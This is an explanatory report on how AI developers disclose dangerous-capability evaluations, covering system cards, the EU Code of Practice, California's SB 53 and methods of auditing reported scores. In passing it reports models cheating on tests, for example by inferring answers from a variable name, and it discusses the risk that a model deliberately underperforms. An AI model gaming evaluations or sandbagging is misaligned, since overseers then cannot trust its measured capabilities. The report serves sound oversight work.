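| Result | 20 of 50 tasks (40%) | 11 of 50 tasks (22%) | |
| 95% confidence interval | 28% to 54% | 13% to 35% | No, but it doesn't cover the other differences |
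| Outcome of every attempt | Published, with token use | Published, with token use | No |
| Transcripts | Available to auditors | Available to auditors | No |

If both reports had met only STREAM's minimum, readers would have learned that the scaffolds differed but perhaps not that the token limits did. They might then have concluded that the developer's scaffold adds 18 points.

The number of attempts alone could explain the gap. If the model's true success rate on single attempts with the common scaffold is 22%, then in five independent attempts at each task it would solve between 22% and 71% of the tasks at least once. The figure is 22% if the model always solves the same 11 tasks and never the others, and 71% if it has a 22% chance on every task. The developer's 40% is well within that range.

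The published outcomes can remove some of the differences before anyone runs a new test. The institute can use its transcripts to check whether any of its 11 successes involved cheating. The developer's file shows that 65 of its 250 attempts succeeded, an average success rate of 26%. Of those successes, 50 came within the first 2 million tokens, which is the institute's limit, so the average at that limit would have been about 20%.

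| Developer's result | Score | Institute's score |
|---|---|---|
| As published: five attempts, 10 million tokens | 40% | 22% |
| Average per attempt, 10 million tokens | 26% | 22% |
| Average per attempt, first 2 million tokens | 20% | 22% |

Most of the apparent advantage of the developer's scaffold came from the extra attempts, and the rest disappears when the token limits match. The 20% is an estimate, because the model might have worked differently if it had known it had only 2 million tokens.

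A like-for-like comparison of the scaffolds would require one more run in the developer's scaffold, with one attempt at each of the 50 tasks and an enforced limit of 2 million tokens per attempt. This run would use at most 100 million tokens, compared with up to 2.5 billion for the developer's original test. Only the scaffold would then differ, if the institute's rule for cheating turns out to be the same. One attempt at each task could reveal only a large difference, so it would be worth repeating the run several times in both scaffolds.

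The institute's 22% isn't evidence against the developer's 40%, because the institute gave the model fewer attempts and fewer tokens. A regulator who wants to know the most the model can do needs a larger run, such as one using the common scaffold with five attempts per task and 10 million tokens per attempt. That would use up to 25 times as many tokens as the smaller run. If the model then solved 27 of the 50 tasks, or 54%, the regulator would know that the model could do more than it had with the developer's scaffold.

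## What do developers' reports disclose in practice?

Developers' reports usually name the tests and give the scores, but rarely include enough detail to fill in a disclosure record like the one above. Token limits and elicitation details are among the most common omissions.

### Three reports graded against STREAM

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, graded the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three graders had helped to write STREAM. They chose companies that were already relatively open about these tests, since some others had published no report on their flagship model or too little to grade. The reports predate STREAM, so a low grade doesn't mean a developer ignored the standard.

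For most tests, two graders worked independently, wrote down their reasons and then worked with the third to settle disagreements. Only one person made the first assessment of the Gemini report, because time was short. The team sent its findings to each company's safety staff and considered their objections before finalising the grades.

The Claude 4 report met at most 11 of 23 applicable criteria for any one test, even counting those it met only in part. The Gemini report met at most 5 of 19. Coverage also varied between tests in the same report. OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 criteria for its open-ended version of ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk.

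Developers could improve their reports a good deal by copying one another. Reed and colleagues found that a report combining the best-graded practice on each criterion would meet 16 of 23 criteria at least in part, eight of them in full. For example, all three developers used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory work. Only Google labelled the confidence intervals for its scores, but unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, it did not give the scores of human experts.

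Google's chart showed only that Gemini 2.5 Pro did somewhat better than earlier Gemini models. The graders added expert scores, which showed Gemini ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. This comparison is much more informative about risk, but it is uneven on VCT, where the experts had to find every correct answer and Gemini had to pick only one.

The o3 report shows how much this difference in format can matter. OpenAI used the easier format, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. When SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models in the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier format had hidden. SecureBio published its recommended format after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI could hardly have warned readers that it was departing from it. But OpenAI had named the format it used,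 so readers could later work out why the two sets of scores differed.

No report met the other seven criteria. None printed a sample question, described its elicitation in full or explained concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusions. Sample questions matter most when a test is private. Anthropic's report includes a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, and readers can't tell whether the questions require the model to recall facts or to plan. A high score would be more worrying if they require planning.

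The grades involve some judgement, and Reed and colleagues expect reasonable people to disagree with some of them. They also had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

### Missing fields in a database of public results

*Evaluation Cards* covers far more results in less depth. It proposes a report format and also compiles about 102,000 published scores from 30 organisations, for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The scores come from leaderboards, evaluation software and direct contributions, and measure general abilities as well as safety.

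The project files each score under up to five levels: a family of related benchmarks, a collection that includes the benchmark, the benchmark itself, a subset of its tasks, and the metric. For example, the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" becomes GPT-5's accuracy, as published by Artificial Analysis, on the advanced part of MATH-500, a benchmark in the MATH family. The database separates scores that share a benchmark name but cover different tasks or use different metrics, so readers are less likely to compare them by mistake.

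The project then checked whether each record included the settings needed to repeat the test. It counted each combination of model, benchmark and metric once, for a total of 50,461.

| Missing information | Share of combinations |
|---|---|
| At least one basic setting | 96.5% |
| Maximum number of tokens | 95.6% |
| Temperature | 93.9% |
| Evaluation plan and limits (agentic tests only) | 100% |

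Benchmark descriptions were also thin. The median benchmark had information for 3 of the 28 fields the project looked for (10.7%).

These figures may exaggerate how much evaluators leave out, because a field counts as missing if it isn't in the database, even if the developer stated it in a long PDF. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the database had results from both the developer and an outside evaluator. The developers' records contained 0.0% of the basic settings on average, compared with 16.6% for the outside evaluators' records. Developers do publish some settings, so the zero may partly reflect gaps in the database. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching record describing them, so the median probably comes from a benchmark without one. Still, a regulator who wants to compare thousands of results needs the settings in machine-readable form, and the database shows that they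 are rarely available that way.

Independent checks are rare too. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those gaps may be due to chance, because the threshold ignores sampling error. The developer was the only source for 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

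### Elicitation at eight developers

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation for models released in 2025. Its table doesn't explain how the institute gathered the evidence, though the entries appear to summarise the developers' own reports. The institute found something to list for three developers:

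| Developer and model | Budget and attempts | Scaffold and tools | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible token limits in cyber tests; pass@5 on long virology tasks | Resets and automatic summaries in one cyber test; a code editor and command line | Prompts revised after studying failures; versions trained not to refuse |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Pass@12 in cyber tests | Tools in cyber tests; scaffolds "where relevant" | Further training and prompting, without stating for which tests |
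| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests; 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of 2 hours in tests of AI research | Scaffolds with reflection loops; tools in cyber tests | Varied prompts in cyber tests and in tests related to weapons |

For Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, the table reads "Not Mentioned". This isn't evidence that those companies did no elicitation.

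An entry in the table may also be too vague for a reader to repeat the test. "Flexible" token limits could mean 100,000 tokens or 100 million. Google's entry on AI research is more useful because it gives the number and length of runs, which show that both plans allowed about 32 hours in total. OpenAI's "where relevant" is the least useful because a reader can't tell which methods were used for which scores.

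### Two system cards from September 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly states that OpenAI tried several elicitation methods, "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant", and that the results are a lower bound on what the model can do. But the card is much more specific about some tests. The next table covers one biological test and two cyber tests. In the first cyber test, ExploitGym, the model has to turn 869 known software flaws into working attacks. In the second, the browser test, OpenAI's experts watched Astra look for unknown flaws in a widely used browser. The table's entries come from the card's written descriptions of these tests, so they may omit details shown in its charts, such as error bars.

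| Condition | Virology questions | ExploitGym | Browser test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | "Astra" | "Astra" | "Astra" |
| Scaffold | Not described | Benchmark version stated, but not the agent's scaffold | Standard Codex scaffold, "Ultra" effort, up to 64 subagents |
| Tools | Not described | Source code, build materials and an example that triggers the flaw; no internet | Source code, debuggers, disassemblers and web access |
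| Budget | Estimated cost, but no token limit | A token cap of unstated size; no time limit | No limit stated; first success after 29 hours |
| Attempts | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Safeguards | Two scores, with refusals counted as wrong and as right | Not stated | Not stated |
| Uncertainty | No interval | No interval | No success rate |

The browser test has the fullest description of the scaffold, but readers can't tell whether Astra succeeded on its first attempt or its tenth. For ExploitGym, OpenAI reports the success rate as a function of output tokens, which lets readers compare models at equal budgets, but it doesn't disclose which scaffold it used.

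OpenAI doesn't report the number of runs even where it probably averaged several. Astra scored 55.78% on 322 virology questions, or 179.6 correct answers. The test gives no partial credit, so the fraction probably comes from averaging several runs. Without the number of runs, readers can't work out how much of the score's uncertainty comes from variation between runs.

The virology test also shows how reporting has improved since the o3 report. OpenAI now uses SecureBio's preferred format, gives the experts' scores and publishes the threshold that would cause concern. Because the new format is harder, Astra's score of 56% is better compared with the 44% that o3 scored in that format. A reader who missed the change and used the 59% from the o3 report would conclude that Astra is slightly worse at virology than o3.

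OpenAI's handling of refusals is a good example of fuller disclosure. It published two scores for each of the four tests of laboratory skills:

| Test | Refusals counted as wrong | Refusals counted as right | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

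Whether Astra crosses the threshold on the tacit knowledge test depends on how refusals are scored. The scores correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or deliberately incomplete answers, and 6 mistakes out of 60. A report that gave only the score counting refusals as wrong would have placed Astra well below the experts.

SecureBio tested a pre-release version of Astra on VCT and reported 57.8%, using a third rule that excludes refused questions. Applying that rule to OpenAI's figures gives about 60%. The 2-point gap could come from the model version, the settings or chance. The card therefore contains three virology scores for Astra, and readers need to know how refusals were counted in each to reconcile them.

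OpenAI also disclosed faults in its tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combines what the model achieves over five attempts. OpenAI warns that the score may be too high because the model may have learned about the flaws in training. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different one and used that. In a test on protein binding, some earlier versions of the model inferred the number of correct answers from a variable named "single_true". OpenAI is retiring that test but doesn't state whether it removed the clue before testing Astra. Removing it might help explain why Astra scored 0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.6%.

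Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 came out the same month. According to its executive summary, the model could help with known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones, and it matched or beat Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 on every cyber evaluation in the card. Anthropic sees no sign that the model can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities.

The two companies' conclusions on biology look similar, but they don't show that the models are equally capable, because each company chose its own tests and thresholds. OpenAI places Astra at its "High" level, which concerns help for novices with known threats, and not at "Critical", which includes help for experts with novel ones.

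A model's name can also be ambiguous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with two levels of safeguards, so "Anthropic's latest model" could mean either.

Even the conditions developers report can be wrong at first. Six days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" in one section. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it corrected the reasoning effort behind Fable's best result on a benchmark from "max" to "high". OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores after finding it had misconfigured the test. All three corrections appear in public change logs, so anyone who cites a system card should give the date of the version they used.

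### Developers' reasons for leaving details out

The strongest reason for withholding details is that they could help someone cause harm. OpenAI doesn't name the browser or operating system that Astra broke into, or describe how the attacks work, because some systems may still be vulnerable. It also doesn't name the software in Sandbox Bench, an internal test with 22 targets, because all but one of the flaws were previously unknown. But it does report that Astra succeeded on 10 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one, and it breaks down the results by type of software. Disclosing the number of attempts or the token cap would reveal little more about an unpatched flaw than these figures do.

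The same concern applies to sample questions about biological weapons, but developers can still publish them. Reed and colleagues suggest removing the most sensitive parts, such as the name of a pathogen, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study. Developers may also worry that future models will train on published questions, but one example would reveal very little of a test.

Some elicitation details are harder to publish safely, because an attacker could reuse a prompt that an evaluator used to draw out a dangerous ability. Reed and colleagues suggest giving those details to an independent party that can confirm the quality of the work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the scope of its redactions. Readers of any report need that information to tell whether the developer withheld a missing condition or forgot to mention it.

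Developers may also withhold details of their scaffolds to protect trade secrets, though this is Reed and colleagues' guess, not something developers told them. A scaffold that took months to build may well be worth protecting. Customers can already use Codex, so OpenAI revealed little by naming it in the browser test. A developer with a secret scaffold could still publish the limits it set and the tools it provided, as Google did with the length and number of its runs. It could also add a score from a public scaffold.

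Lack of time before release justifies limited testing more than it justifies limited reporting. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days, tested its capabilities on five tasks and called the evaluation preliminary. UK AISI couldn't complete its agentic tests of how well people can monitor Astra's reasoning. More time would have helped both reach firmer conclusions, but they could still describe the limits of their work. METR also disclosed that Anthropic was able to review and edit its summary.

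Evaluators choose the token limit and the number of attempts when they set up a test, so reporting them takes almost no extra time. Other details, such as the number of questions or the experts' scores, are often in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Developers can add anything they missed after the release. OpenAI updated the Astra card on three dates in the four weeks after publication.

Developers might also want to keep their reports short, but the seven conditions in the table on Astra would take only a few lines per test. Length is a poor guide to how much a report discloses about its tests. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's much longer ones, but a short card that included the seven conditions would be more useful for comparing scores than a long one that omitted them.

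## What do laws and official codes require to be reported?

The European Union's code of practice covers most of what a regulator needs to compare two evaluations, but developers send the details to a government office and have to publish at most a summary. California requires large developers to publish their results, but a summary is enough, and the law doesn't mention scaffolds, token limits or test environments. A developer could comply fully in both places and still not publish enough for the public to tell why its score differs from another developer's.

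### Who has to report in the European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". A systemic risk comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. These companies must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

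The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out the details. Signing the Code is voluntary, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company that doesn't sign can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. However, the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

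The Act's rules have applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to make older ones comply. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules by requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering a recall. Article 101 also allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

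The Commission's power to request information may be the most useful for comparing evaluations. If a developer's report leaves out the token limit or the outcome of each attempt, the Commission can ask for it.

### What the EU's Model Report contains

A company that has signed the Code must write a Safety and Security Model Report before it releases a model with systemic risk. It must send the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, and may redact that copy only on the basis of national security law.

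| Subject | What the Model Report must contain |
|---|---|
| Results | All evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks |
| Method | How the evaluators ran each test, what tasks it included and how they scored it |
| Elicitation | How the evaluators elicited the model's capabilities |
| Comparisons | How scores compare with human baselines, between model versions and between evaluation settings |
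| Samples | At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation |
| Resources | The access and other resources that internal and external evaluators had |
| Model | The versions on the market, how their safeguards differ, and the system prompt |
| Conclusion | Why the company considers the risks acceptable, and what would undermine that conclusion |

These requirements don't mention the scaffold or the token limit. But an appendix lists "test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding, and tools" among the things evaluators can adapt when they elicit a model's capabilities, so a full description of the elicitation should presumably cover them. A developer might still write only that it used "advanced scaffolding and a generous token budget", and the AI Office would then have to decide whether that counts as a description.

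The random samples improve on what developers usually publish, but five transcripts is a small sample. CAISI found successful cheating in at least 4.8% of transcripts on its version of CVE-Bench. At that rate, five random transcripts would have only about a 22% chance of including at least one case of cheating. The AI Office would need about 61 transcripts for a 95% chance. It can ask for a larger sample, and probably should do so routinely for agentic tests.

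The AI Office may also receive the evaluation details after a company releases the model. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, the company must send an interim report that justifies the release and describes any material changes in the wider risks. The interim report doesn't have to include the evaluation results or methods.

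Companies must update the Model Report when something materially undermines their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The Code's examples include giving the model more tools or more inference compute (the computing power it uses while running). A new scaffold or a much larger token budget could therefore require an update even if the model hasn't changed. Companies must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model's capabilities and tendencies haven't changed.

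The public sees far less. Companies must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it. The summary must describe the risk assessment results at a high level, which is unlikely to give an outside evaluator enough detail to repeat a test.

### How rigorous the evaluations have to be

Appendix 3 of the Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if its results are as accurate as possible within the test setting, and external validity if they are a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside that setting. A result is reproducible if others can consistently get it using the same data, code and conditions.

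Under the definitions of these terms, a company can demonstrate external validity by documenting the test environment and how it differs from the real world. For internal validity, it can disclose the environment's parameters, use large enough samples, inspect transcripts and repeat the test with different prompts and safeguards. For reproducibility, it can give the AI Office its code, data and elicitation techniques, or point to a successful peer review.

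All of these are examples rather than requirements. One company might send the AI Office everything needed to rerun a test, while another relies on a peer review. Both could comply, but the AI Office could independently check only the first company's score.

The rules on elicitation are stricter. Evaluators must use at least state-of-the-art techniques and reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. Their elicitation must at least match the abilities of likely misusers in the company's risk scenario, and it must reflect the model's expected use, including similar scaffolds and tools. A score from a minimal common scaffold would therefore rarely be enough.

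How much elicitation this requires depends on who the company expects to misuse the model. For theft of model weights, the Code describes outside attackers comparable to ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. It gives no such figures for people who misuse a model. A company that plans for a lone novice could stop its elicitation much earlier than one that plans for a criminal group. At UK AISI's average cost of about $10 per attempt at its cyber tasks, €1 million would pay for roughly 100,000 attempts, far more than any evaluator would normally make. The AI Office therefore needs to know which attacker each company assumed before it compares their scores.

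Companies must also give evaluators enough time, computing power and engineering support to find software faults or refusals that lower a score. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, twice as long as METR had with Claude Opus 5.5. Independent external evaluators must test the model as well, unless it counts as "similarly safe" or the company searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator.

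### The exemption for similarly safe models

A model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it compares well with a reference model whose risks the company has reason to consider acceptable. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment. The company must also know the reference model well. Under the Code, this is presumed for any model the company developed itself.

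The new model must then meet three conditions:

- The company doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. Minor gains that don't materially increase the risk are allowed.
- The company knows of no other difference that is likely to increase the risk materially.

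If the model qualifies for every systemic risk, the company can skip the external evaluators, the public summary and the six-monthly updates. This saves a lot of work on minor releases, but the level of scrutiny then depends on a comparison that is easy to get wrong.

Suppose both models score 60% on a benchmark of 200 questions. Unless the company compares the results question by question, the 95% margin on the difference is nearly plus or minus 10 percentage points, so the new model could be considerably more capable. Under the Code, companies should leave a wide enough safety margin for such measurement errors, though it doesn't specify how wide. Equal scores on a small benchmark therefore shouldn't be enough to show that the new model is no more capable.

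The choice of scaffold could also decide whether the exemption applies. An older model might score 60% in a scaffold built for it, while its successor scores 58% in that scaffold but 72% in one that suits it better. The company would violate the elicitation rules if it relied on the 58% while knowing of a better scaffold. But it might never have looked for one, and the exemption removes the outside evaluator who could have noticed. The AI Office could reduce this risk by asking for both models' results in both scaffolds.

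### What California requires large developers to publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The enacted text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires all of them to publish a "transparency report" by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified model. Most developers only have to include basic facts in the report, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

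Under SB 53, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also disclose summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can do this in a system card. The law encourages but doesn't require them to follow industry best practice in these disclosures.

The law doesn't specify how detailed the summaries must be. A developer could probably comply by writing that it tested the model's cyber capabilities, found them below its threshold and involved one outside evaluator. In its findings, the legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law sets no standard format for evaluation results.

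Developers' own safety frameworks could create more specific duties. Large developers must publish and comply with a framework that explains, among other things, how they define capability thresholds and approach national and international standards. A developer that commits in its framework to reporting the token limit and scaffold for every cyber test would be in violation if it left them out. The same omission might be legal if the framework required only "appropriate documentation", which gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

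SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. Suppose a developer claims that its model can't carry out serious cyberattacks, based on a test with 1 million tokens per attempt, but knows that the model succeeded in another test with 50 million. The claim could well be misleading, but the state would have to learn about the other test, perhaps from an employee. The law protects employees who work on assessing serious safety risks if they report a violation to the attorney general.

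Developers can redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months.

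In California, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. The EU could fine a company with $20 billion in annual revenue up to $600 million. The bad publicity from a California penalty may matter more than the money.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how to put SB 53 into practice. It describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the claims. California still has to make important choices, including which companies to cover and how detailed the safety frameworks should be. The report also concludes that the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

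That last point is a serious limitation for now, because officials can't verify a score from a summary alone. One of the report's authors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, although both worked on the report in earlier jobs.

### New state laws on audits

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks.

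GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to establish the auditor designation and its criteria. Applicants must state which benchmarks, metrics and methods they intend to use. Once designated, they must send the agency and the legislature an annual report summarising their standards and methods. These disclosures could show whether auditors test models in similar ways, but they won't show the configuration used to produce a particular score.

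SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire auditors, but it gives them a modest incentive to do so. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can consider an audit that followed a recognised standard, although the audit doesn't decide the case. The agency must also try to align its criteria with existing audit standards to promote "consistency, comparability, and reliability". On that basis, it could ask auditors to record the scaffold, the token limit and the number of attempts.

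According to Singer and colleagues, SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 includes annual audits from 2028, which could let someone outside the company regularly see evidence that the public summaries omit.

Newsom also called on the federal government to adopt "robust, national regulations", in a statement that appears in MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a national law with weaker reporting duties could leave readers with less information than they have now.

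### Voluntary commitments in the United States and Britain

Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, pledging to work with an external auditor or evaluator. A company that abandoned the pledge would face no penalty under the accord. The pledge could still lead to better reports, especially if auditors refuse to vouch for a score without seeing its configuration.

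Britain also relies on cooperation. On 12 October 2026, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the practices it considers most urgent and how it plans to develop them with industry. The statement is not binding, but it may influence developers, particularly those that already work with AISI.

AISI gets access to models before deployment under voluntary agreements with major developers. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* shows how fragile this access can be. In September, AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The White House had also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until after a US review. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later confirmed that AISI was testing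 the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

AISI can run its own tests and record every condition, which is better for comparisons than any developer's summary. But without a legal right of access, it may not get to test the most capable model.

### One evaluation under different rules

| | EU Code | California's SB 53 | California's SB 813 | UK agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
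| Who reports | Companies that sign and provide models with systemic risk | Frontier developers, but only large ones report results | Designated verification organisations | No legal duty to report |
| Who receives it | The AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | The public | A state agency and the legislature | AISI gets access and runs its own tests |
| What it covers | Relevant results, methods, elicitation and samples | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | Summaries of standards and methods | Depends on the agreement |
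| Scaffold | An example of what elicitation can adapt | Not named | Not named | No legal requirement |
| Token limit | "Test-time compute" is an example of what elicitation can adapt | Not named | Not named | No legal requirement |
| Environment | Documenting it is one way to show validity | Not named | Not named | No legal requirement |
| After a breach | The Commission can use its powers if the company has broken the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | The agency can have grounds to end the designation | No legal penalty |

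The EU and California also differ in which risks they cover. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It counts cyberattacks only if the model carries them out with no meaningful human oversight. The Code covers models that make large-scale attacks much easier for human hackers. It also covers large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour, which isn't listed in California's definition.

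Because of these differences, an evaluation could satisfy one set of rules but not the other. The table applies to a developer that is subject to both sets of rules and meets all its other duties.

| Invented case | EU Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A large developer publishes a cyber score and a one-paragraph summary, and gives the AI Office nothing more | Falls short | Probably enough |
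| It sends the AI Office a complete Model Report and publishes nothing | Enough if a public summary isn't necessary | Falls short |
| It tests whether the model can attack a network alone, but not how much it helps human hackers | Probably falls short | Probably enough |
| It uses no outside evaluator for a much more capable model, although qualified ones are available | Falls short | Enough if it reports that none took part and its framework didn't promise one |
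| A developer with revenue of $300 million publishes no evaluation results but reports them fully to the AI Office | Enough if a public summary isn't necessary | Enough |

A developer that wants to satisfy both could write the full Model Report for the AI Office and publish a version with the dangerous details removed.

### The case for detailed rules and the case for flexible ones

California deliberately made SB 53 flexible. An analysis by the California Assembly calls it "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) describes the law as "foundational but limited" and finds that it only partly or vaguely meets ten principles for governing AI, including safety and accountability.

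There is a good argument for flexible rules. Singer and colleagues point out that AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in ineffective policies, while late ones may leave the public exposed. For example, OpenAI recommended the benchmark SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July, so a law requiring developers to report scores on it would already be out of date.

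A fixed test method could also hide progress, for example by setting a token limit too low for newer models. Some room for judgement helps companies that find a better method. The Code allows for this by recognising alternatives that achieve equal or better safety with less effort, and it lets smaller companies provide less detail.

Detailed rules make reports easier to compare and to enforce. An official can see in minutes whether a report gives a token limit, but may need weeks and outside experts to dispute a claim that the elicitation was "state of the art". Detailed rules also protect careful developers. At present, a company that tests more thoroughly may report a more alarming score than a competitor that stopped early, and readers can't see why.

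The objections to detailed rules apply mostly to rules about how to test. A rule requiring evaluators to use 2 million tokens would soon be outdated, but a rule requiring them to state their token limit would not. Lawmakers could therefore require a short list of disclosures, such as the model version, scaffold, budget, number of attempts, environment and safeguards, and let evaluators choose the values.

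A list of required disclosures can become outdated. A list written a few years ago might not have included the number of subagents a model could use, yet OpenAI allowed GPT-6 Astra up to 64 in its browser test. The list should therefore be in guidance that officials can revise, with a general duty to report any other condition likely to change the score.

The EU could do this without changing the law, because companies must read the Code together with the AI Office's guidance on the Act. It would be harder in California. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027, but it doesn't expressly authorise any agency to decide what a transparency report must contain. Until the legislature changes that, the quickest option is for large developers to put the list in their own safety frameworks, where the attorney general could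 enforce it.

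## How can an auditor check a report, including the parts kept from the public?

An auditor can read a report for gaps, recompute its scores, inspect the transcripts, rerun the test or run an independent one. Each check generally needs more access than the one before and gives stronger evidence. The weaker checks are still necessary, because they can catch errors that the stronger ones miss.

### Five levels of checking

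| Check | What the auditor needs | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read for completeness | The report and a list of required disclosures | Missing conditions, such as the token limit | False statements and badly designed tests |
| Recompute the scores | The outcome of every attempt and the scoring rules | Arithmetic errors, unexplained exclusions and wrong intervals | Wrong grades, and attempts missing from the file |
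| Inspect transcripts | Full logs, the tasks and the intended solutions | Cheating, refusals, broken tools and grading errors | Abilities that better elicitation would have brought out |
| Rerun the test | The same model, scaffold, environment and tasks, and money for computing | Lucky results, and conditions that the report left out | Faults in the test, which the rerun repeats |
| Run an independent test | Access to the model, ideally without safeguards, plus time and skilled staff | Weak elicitation by the developer | Mistakes in the developer's own score, and abilities that the auditor also fails to elicit |

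In an invented example, a developer reports that its model solved 18 of 60 cyber tasks (30%), with one attempt at each, and concludes that the model is below its 40% threshold for concern.

The auditor first notices that the report gives no token limit. Anyone with the public report can look for gaps like this, but that can't show whether the stated conditions are true.

The developer then sends a file with the outcome of every attempt: 18 successes, 8 refusals and 34 other failures. The reported 30% is correct if refusals count as failures, but the score is 35% if they are excluded. An auditor can recompute a score from such a file in minutes, but the Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that researchers have had few incentives to clean, document and release results in this form.

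More seriously, the transcripts show that a faulty command line ended 9 of the 34 failed attempts. If the model could have solved those 9 tasks and the 8 it refused, its score would have been 58%, so the test doesn't show that the model is below the threshold. If the auditor can read only a sample of transcripts, it should choose the sample itself. It should also compare the number of transcripts with the developer's computing records, which may reveal runs that the developer didn't hand over.

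When the auditor reruns the test, the model solves 17 tasks, very close to the published result, but only because the command line is still broken. Reproducing a score therefore doesn't show that the test was sound.

Finally, the auditor tests a version of the model that doesn't refuse, using the auditor's own scaffold and a larger token budget. The model solves 29 tasks, or 48%, and crosses the threshold. If it had solved only 15, the auditor couldn't have concluded that the model was safe, since the auditor's scaffold might have been worse than the developer's.

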